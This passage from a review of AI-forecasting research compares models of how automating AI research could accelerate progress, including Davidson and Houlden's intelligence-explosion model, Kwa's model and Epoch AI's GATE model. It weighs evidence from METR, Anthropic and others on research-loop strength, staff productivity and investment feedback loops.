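The forecast by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begins where Kwa's model never arrives, with AI that can do all AI research. They suppose that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, so any acceleration must come from software. Their equations are:

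dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

R = (b·L)^α · (c·C)^(1−α)

L = d·S

S is the level of software, R is research input, and a, b, c and d are constants. The third equation closes the loop, because better software supplies proportionally more research labour. S covers more than algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and Houlden also count gains in capability and thinking speed, which they convert into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers.

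This model holds computing power fixed, so returns to research are r = λα/β. The median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2 and progress accelerates at first. The model then reduces r by a constant amount with every doubling of software, until r reaches zero at a ceiling. It sets the ceiling between 6 and 16 years of progress away, measured at recent rates.

They sampled these values and an initial speed-up of between 2-fold and 32-fold, and obtained the following probabilities.

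| Total AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Total progress here includes the usual contribution from computing power. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress is equivalent to six years of software progress. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models barely changed the probabilities. They reached the same broad conclusion with a version in which AI helps more and more before full automation.

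#### How much comes from the initial speed-up

Even if rapid progress is very likely, the loop may not cause most of it. When AI takes over the research, the median initial speed-up is 8-fold. If progress stayed that fast for a year, it would amount to eight years of software progress, or four years of overall AI progress.

With every parameter at its median, the model gives slightly less than this. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, or 3.25 years of total progress. Each doubling is shorter than the last until the ninth, which takes 86% as long as the first. After that, r is below 1 and the doublings lengthen. At these values the loop keeps progress fast for a while, but approaching the ceiling more than cancels the acceleration. The most extreme outcomes require a high r, a distant ceiling or a large initial speed-up, and usually more than one of these.

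The estimate of r is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, based on data from image-recognition systems. They raise this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because the systems researchers work with would stop getting larger, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have declined by the time AI does all the research. Leaving out the last two adjustments would more than double r, while making them slightly larger would put it below 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

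They estimate a chance of about 20% that progress would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

### The strength of the loop in each model

The models disagree more about how strong the loop is, relative to the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, than about whether it exists. Dividing AI's contribution to research speed by that tendency gives a ratio, which equals r once AI does all the research. If staff and computing power are fixed, progress accelerates only if this ratio is above 1.

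| Model | Exogenous | Endogenous | Ratio at median or middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, after full coding automation | Constant computing power | Software, AI's effect on research speed | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant computing power | Software, AI research labour | 1.2 at the start |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Growing staff and computing power | Efficiency, coding automation, research taste | 0.8 for research taste alone |
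| Kwa | Growing staff and computing power | Efficiency, automated share of tasks | 0.1 |

Davidson and Houlden's model differs from Kwa's in two assumptions. The first is how much useful labour better software provides. Davidson and Houlden assume that after full automation, 1% better software supplies 1% more research labour. In Kwa's model, where some tasks always need people, 1% more efficiency gives people at most about 0.35% more labour for each remaining task. The second assumption is the balance between the value of labour and the difficulty of finding new ideas.

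Changing only one of the assumptions does not produce acceleration. If AI labour in Kwa's model rose in proportion to efficiency, the ratio would be 0.21/0.65, or about 0.3. If Davidson and Houlden's model had Kwa's slower link between software and labour, the ratio would be about 0.4. The comparison is rough because the models use different units for software, but it suggests that we could not tell whether full automation would cause acceleration without better evidence on returns to research.

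Forecasters usually choose between models by backtesting, which means running each model from an earlier date and comparing its forecast with what happened. Kwa would like to do this but thinks it probably isn't feasible. The main effect his model adds is AI automating AI research, which happened very little before 2025. Older data can test the assumptions about staff, computing power and diminishing returns, but versions with and without the loop would fit those data almost equally well.

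It will take time to tell from new data which version is more accurate. In the middle case of Kwa's model, efficiency is 4% higher with the loop than without it after one year and 37% higher after three years.

Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research could test the models sooner. METR estimates that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold in 2026. With Kwa's middle values, a speedup that large would require AI to do about 92% of research tasks, a level his model does not reach until late 2029. If METR's estimate is reliable, either AI labour contributes more to research than Kwa assumed, or automation has advanced much faster than his model predicts.

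## Measurements of how strongly AI speeds up AI research

The forecasting models disagree mainly about the strength of the research loop, which Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate from published data. They split the loop into three links and multiply the elasticities:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

This ratio ranges from 0.1 in Kwa's model to as much as 2.8 in the *AI 2027* model. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the ratio is above 1.

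### A calibration from published figures

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year in their figures.

They estimate the link from efficiency to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models Epoch AI has scored, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so it also adds about 4.5 points. In the units of their equation, this is an elasticity of 6.5.

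The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that last effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate a rough average. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not yet clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. A loop strength of 1 would require an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

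A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose staff and computing power grow at steady rates. Each 1% of progress they produce leads to another 0.56% through better AI, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total that approaches 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3%. Progress would eventually settle at 2.3 times its pace without the loop, rather than explode. So a doubling in the speed of AI progress doesn't by itself show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

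Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, but the returns to research are uncertain too.

### Evidence on returns to research

The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. One estimate of the efficiency gain across all stages of development is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the returns are 2.1 and the loop strength is 1.2, which reverses the conclusion.

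Other evidence points towards lower returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale of training but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithmic progress may therefore depend on developers training ever larger models, and would contribute less if the stock of chips were fixed.

The growth of research effort is also partly a guess. It should be an average of the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending, but laboratories do not publish those shares. The shares matter little for staff and chips because the two grow at similar rates. Staff at the leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. The share matters more for AI labour, which may be growing much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding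 systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour made up 10% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total effort would be growing almost sevenfold a year, and a tripling of efficiency would imply returns of only 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI labour's share of spending is still small.

An older line of work uses longer histories. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the pace of software progress in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms of 2017 could match the results of those from 2012 with an eighteenth of the computing power to run, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the returns above 1.

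Like Tadepalli's, their method leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which may make the returns look too high. But it also measures software progress mostly by savings in computing power, which may make the returns look too low, because it misses new abilities that earlier systems lacked no matter how much computing power they used.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson agree with a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil and others that past software progress would have slowed if the number of human researchers had stayed fixed. Keeping the same pace took more and more effort, as it did in farming and semiconductors. Any self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to come from AI's contribution to research.

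#### Whether computing power limits that contribution

AI labour will add little if experiments need chips that a laboratory doesn't have. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this constraint in 2025 by comparing how laboratories' spending on researchers and computing power changes with their prices. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that can easily replace researchers with computing power will spend a larger share of its budget on computing power, while a laboratory that needs both in fixed proportions will spend a smaller share.

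Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, a laboratory with ten times the computing power may still run only as many useful experiments as before, and its spending pattern would have to be interpreted differently. Eth and Davidson expect the shortage of experiments to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

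### Evidence on researchers' productivity

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The calibration combines the median answer with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

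There are good reasons to distrust self-reported speedups. In METR's randomised trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. AI has improved too much since then for that result to describe current tools, but it shows why people's impressions need checking. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. That month METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a separate staff survey. METR judged that the staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and its framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer similar questions inaccurately.

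Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower figure, with low confidence. Its best guess is that AI had the same effect as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It adds that well-informed Anthropic employees probably believe the figure is closer to 1.5 than to 4.

#### What eight times as much code means

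Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa nevertheless argues that the figure is evidence about the rest of an engineer's work. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI had sped up the other work too.

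Alternatively, much of the additional code may be worth less. One reply to Kwa describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones only about as often as before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This example could support either side, because if nobody would have spent four years on those errors, Anthropic gained less than four years of labour. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR reject his assumptions.

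#### How much the result depends on the inputs

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on research, because labour is only one input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is also a third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold.

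The table changes one input at a time. Its last column assumes that the loop's strength stays constant and that outside inputs grow steadily.

| Change to the calibration | Loop strength | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 | Keeps accelerating |
| Staff are 1.55 times as productive instead of 4 times | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
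| Labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 times |

The average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the loop's strength changed along the way. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.2 times as productive and the last eight made it 3.3 times as productive. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the loop's strength would have risen from 0.15 to 0.97. Cunningham and colleagues think it probably is rising, and point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

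Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle link without relying on self-reported productivity. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the effect on total effort. At 30%, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending for the loop to reach 1, and at 15% even a share of 100% would barely be enough. The 15% to 30% range combines two studies of different tasks and model generations, and nobody outside the laboratories knows AI labour's current share of spending.

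### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic began publishing a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Based on internal documents and Slack messages, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration between people and AI, and none was at AL5.

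By the reasoning in Kwa's model, if AI did that 26% without supervision, staff would have 1.35 times as much labour for each remaining task. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because AI also helps with the rest. The index is therefore a better measure of how quickly AI's role is growing than of how much faster research goes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

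Experiments show more clearly which parts of research AI does well. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The task suits AI because the goal and scoring method are fixed in advance.

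Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the model's proposal with the researcher's. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the improvement between models is more informative.

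### Gains that may run out quickly

The calibration treats AI's contribution as a steady increase in research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose that it comes in jumps instead. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low ones. If h is the share within the agent's reach, then:

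apples remaining = h·e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−b·y)

The variables x and y are the amounts of money spent on agents and people, and a and b are the rates at which agents and people find apples. Agents appear only in the first term. If h is 0.4 and nobody else works on the problem, agents can reduce the remaining apples from 100% to 60% at most. Running the same agent twice therefore does not double the benefit, though hiring a second person might.

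A better model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, which brings another one-time gain. The loop sustains itself only if each generation finds enough new improvements to make the next generation's gain larger than its own. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the time horizon must improve AI's research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

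The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work for two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. He called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, participants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Muon, a training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved around 1% each.

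In a July 2026 experiment, METR compared agents with people on the same training problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed increase, but its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run.

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than their model implies, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery may open up new work for agents. Their model also leaves out the help AI gives people, which the staff surveys try to measure. Its main lesson for measurement is that a test soon after a new AI model arrives can exaggerate the lasting benefit, because the agent is still making the easiest improvements.

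### Whether the capability trend already contains the loop

Like the trend in coding uplift, a capability trend already includes whatever help AI gave researchers while the data accumulated. If the feedback loop's strength stays constant, the trend line is steeper in the long run but still straight. If the loop gets stronger, the line should bend upwards.

The ECI began rising faster in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but that timing does not fit well with AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic released its coding agent a year later, and even then studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Other changes in 2024 explain the rise more simply. For example, OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which can raise scores on mathematics and coding even if research goes no faster.

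The ECI has since risen at a fairly steady rate, showing little sign of a strengthening loop across the industry. Before METR's latest findings, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Todd also looks at the price of computing power. If algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips, each chip does more valuable work, so the price should rise. Prices may have started to rise, but growing demand from ordinary customers would have the same effect.

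METR's time horizon is also growing faster, doubling about every four months instead of every seven, but reasoning training may be a cause here too. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Further acceleration therefore might not show up until METR has longer tasks.

Naam's figures for real tasks at OpenAI are evidence against a broad acceleration, but they are compatible with faster progress on benchmarks, whose tasks are more clearly defined than most work inside a company.

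### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the AI Futures Project's November forecast, is the best evidence of a recent change. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

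The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. thezvi points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better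 guide.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for AI alone.

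If 1.7 were the long-run pace, it would imply a loop strength of about 0.4, which is below the threshold and close to the calibration. But the pace would also pass through 1.7 on its way up if the loop strength were above 1. To distinguish the two cases, METR would need to check whether the pace keeps rising even when staff and computing power are not growing any faster.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. With returns to research of 1, a doubling of research effort would put the loop above its threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above the older one. This calculation again treats staff productivity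 as total research effort.

The gap between 12 and 1.7 shows how misleading that can be. In Kwa's forecasting model, labour has an elasticity of about 0.21, so twelve times as much labour would raise research output only 1.7-fold. The match with the 1.7 above may be a coincidence, since staff probably overestimate their gains, but it shows that a very large effect on individual work can be consistent with a modest effect on progress.

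METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration. Readers can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Globaia, Anthropic had planned a check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped it before METR reached conclusions.

How a company words its estimate also matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed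 low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Data that laboratories could publish

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that the company would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

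Several of the numbers that the calibration lacks would reveal little about methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would give better estimates of efficiency growth
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and AI labour, with the growth of each
- the share of technical advances that came from AI.

Laboratories could also find out how much computing power limits research by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, then AI labour will soon run short of experiments to work on. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of each would be more reliable but expensive, although AI labour could replace some of the human researchers.

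A laboratory could measure the most uncertain link directly in a randomised trial, by assigning successive models to different teams at random and comparing how much research each team completed. For two models one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 15%, which may take many teams. Comparing models several points apart would take fewer, since the difference at the threshold would be about 85% for four points.

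## Models in which investment responds to AI capability

Kwa's forecasting model takes future computing power from a fixed schedule, so better AI never brings in more money for chips. In reality, developers can afford larger data centres partly because their earlier models succeeded. The investment loop works in four steps:

1. A developer releases a more capable model.
2. Customers pay more for it, or investors agree to finance the next one.
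3. The developer spends the money on chips, data and research.
4. Larger training runs and more experiments produce a better model.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can describe a single company, whose income is its revenue, or the whole economy, whose income is GDP. A single company can buy twice as many chips without raising their price much, but if the whole industry tries to, the price rises until manufacturers build more factories.

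### Epoch AI's GATE model

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025), follows the loop through the world economy. It has three modules:

- **AI development** converts spending into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
- **Automation** converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
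- **The economy** combines people, digital workers, capital and natural resources to produce output, part of which pays for the next round of AI development.

AI spending can go to chips, hardware research or software research. Progress in each kind of research follows the Jones equation, with money in place of researchers. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards.

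In GATE, AI speeds up research only by raising output, which leaves more money to spend on research. AI does none of the research itself, so GATE contains the investment loop without the research loop. Davidson and Houlden model the opposite case, in which AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed.

#### How the investor looks ahead

In GATE, a single planner, rather than separate companies and investors, divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows how much computation full automation requires and how much output will follow, so it has a reason to buy chips years before AI produces much.

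Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. For ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, the cost of adding an amount I to an existing stock K is:

cost = I + a·I²/(2K)

The constant a is roughly the number of years over which the stock can double without serious extra cost. If a is 2 and the stock is 100, adding 10 in a year costs 11, adding 50 costs 75, and adding 100 costs 200. Computing power also becomes more expensive the faster the planner expands it, because the semiconductor supply chain cannot grow quickly. Chips also lose value fast. GATE caps total computation based on the heat it would release into the environment.

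Users of GATE can make the planner less confident by turning on the uncertainty option, which has it consider several possible relationships between computation and automation. These are identical up to some level of automation, after which all but one plateau. The planner can rule out a pessimistic possibility only when automation passes the level where that possibility predicted a plateau. Because the true relationship in GATE always leads to full automation, what the planner learns can only make it more optimistic. The option can therefore show cautious investment, but not a boom that ends because AI falls short of expectations.

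#### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation.

The default settings give even more extreme results. With them, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner justifies a huge upfront investment. The same settings also produce a forecast of 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

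In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, even though extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Under the default settings of GATE's production equation, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks raises the economy's total labour input at most 2.5-fold, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. This limits how large the economy can get, but reaching the limit within five years would require labour input to grow by 20% a year. AI must keep taking over new tasks to sustain that pace, and the limit rises to 5.8-fold when AI does half the tasks and about 345-fold when it does 90%.

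Potlogea and Ho made three changes to moderate the results. The planner undervalued research by a factor of 10 and believed there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers could not change jobs. Growth then reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still exceeded 30% around full automation. Undervaluing research barely affected initial investment. Adding uncertainty about automation lowered it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

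Potlogea and Ho see the gap between GATE and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see important errors in GATE. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task with enough computation. An investor who doubts that, or who expects robots for physical work to be expensive, has good reason to spend less.

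In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own predictions. *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration to real-world data as remaining work.

#### What the reviewers criticised

In a review on the Epoch AI website, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of hardware, software and bottlenecks. His main concern was that a single constant determines how well AI labour and human labour substitute for each other. In practice the relationship may change, because AI that now makes experienced professionals more valuable by doing routine work for them could later supervise or replace them.

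Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and competition would change the planner's choices. Companies may invest less than the planner because competitors benefit from their discoveries, or they may invest more in the hope of winning a monopoly. GATE's research option is mainly meant to represent underinvestment, but users can also set it to represent overinvestment. Golub noted that slower development might be better for society, since companies also ignore some of the risks that AI creates for others.

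In a review also on the Epoch AI website, Ryan Greenblatt praised GATE for modelling how automation earns money and how that money pays for chip factories. But he thought that its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman AI, which might do much better research or find faster ways to build factories. He also objected that GATE does not separate computing power for research experiments from computing power for training. This could be a large omission, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

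Greenblatt thought GATE's fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, while Potlogea and Ho thought the growth in its default forecast was too fast. Both views can be right, because GATE may overestimate how quickly the economy responds to partial automation and underestimate how quickly AI improves once it does research.

### Several research sectors that help one another

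A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, models two kinds of feedback loop. Research in one sector, such as software, speeds up research in others, and economic output finances research in every sector.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in such a network. The modeller makes a square table, M, of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which one quantity grows faster when another is 1% higher. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

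ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(M) is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Suppose all the quantities rise together, in a mix chosen so that their speeds of improvement rise in the same proportions as the quantities. The eigenvalue is the rise in the speeds divided by the rise in the quantities. If it is above 1, growth rates increase as the network advances.

Take two sectors, software and chip design, with these invented elasticities:

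| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Speed of chip progress | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Neither sector could sustain acceleration by itself, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Two such sectors accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so growth accelerates, with a largest eigenvalue of 1.04.

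A bottleneck in such a network appears as a lower elasticity. If a shortage of factory capacity delays new chips so much that their effect on software drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the first product becomes 0.04 and the eigenvalue falls to 0.96. Growth then slows, even though software research works as well as before.

In one of the working paper's simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in the other sectors, and growth becomes singular within six years. So an explosion in this model does not require near-complete automation in every sector. The six-year figure is less informative, because Ord's objection to finite dates applies here too. For example, a new chip design speeds up software research only after a manufacturer has produced the chips. To judge how far growth would get, a forecaster needs to know how quickly the elasticities fall as the sectors advance, which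 the initial eigenvalue does not show.

### Adding money to the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues use the same theory to add money to their own model. Acceleration is self-sustaining when three terms add up to more than 1:

research loop + y·(t + d) + y·c·e/β > 1

The first term is the strength of the research loop, for which they have a rough estimate. The other symbols are elasticities, apart from β, which again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find:

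- y is the response of income to capability.
- t and d are the responses of capability to training compute and data.
- c is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.
- e is the response of algorithmic progress to the computing power used for research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

The middle term covers spending on larger training runs and better data. It does not depend on algorithmic research, so in principle this loop could sustain acceleration without better algorithms. The last term covers spending on computing power for research.

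A research loop with a strength of 0.6, close to the calibration's estimate of 0.56, cannot sustain acceleration alone. Money loops that add 0.4 would bring the total to the threshold of 1, and stronger ones would push it above. Studies that measure only the research loop could therefore correctly find it too weak to sustain acceleration alone, but miss an acceleration driven by both kinds of loop together.

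The condition assumes that 1% more income buys 1% more computing power and data. If chip prices rise with demand, so that 1% more spending buys only 0.7% more, the money loops shrink from 0.4 to 0.28 and the sum falls from 1 to 0.88.

#### How strong the money loops might be

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the strength of the money loops, but some of their other figures can be used to calculate it roughly. In the units of their calibration, t and c are both 6.5. If returns to research are 1, computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, and data add nothing, the money loops have a combined strength of 6.5 × y × (1 + 2/3), or about 10.8 × y. For the loops to contribute 0.4, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) must raise income by about 3.7%.

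Whether the combined strength of the loops exceeds the threshold of 1 depends almost entirely on whose income is counted. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%, and the money loops would have a strength of 0.85. Adding a research loop of 0.6 brings the total to 1.45, well above the threshold. But revenue can also grow as customers gradually adopt existing models. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total would be about 1.02, too close to the threshold to tell whether it is exceeded.

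The money loops would be much weaker for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. With AI capability rising 14 points a year, this is about 0.02% per point, which would give the money loops a strength of 0.002.

The two results apply to different stages of AI's growth. While AI is a small industry, it can attract money from the rest of the economy, so its budget can grow far faster than total output. As its share of the economy rises, its budget can keep growing at that pace only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster too. A forecaster who estimates the loop's strength from today's company revenue and holds it constant would miss this change.

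### What happens when growth in computing power slows

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is an increase of 77%. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass $10 trillion about five and a half years after 2025. The table compares this path with a world economy of $100 trillion that grows by 3% a year.

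| Year | Spending at 77% yearly growth (trillions) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.4 | 0.4% |
| 2026 | $0.7 | 0.7% |
| 2028 | $2.3 | 2% |
| 2030 | $7.1 | 6% |
| 2031 | $12.6 | 11% |
| 2033 | $39 | 31% |
| 2035 | $124 | 92% |

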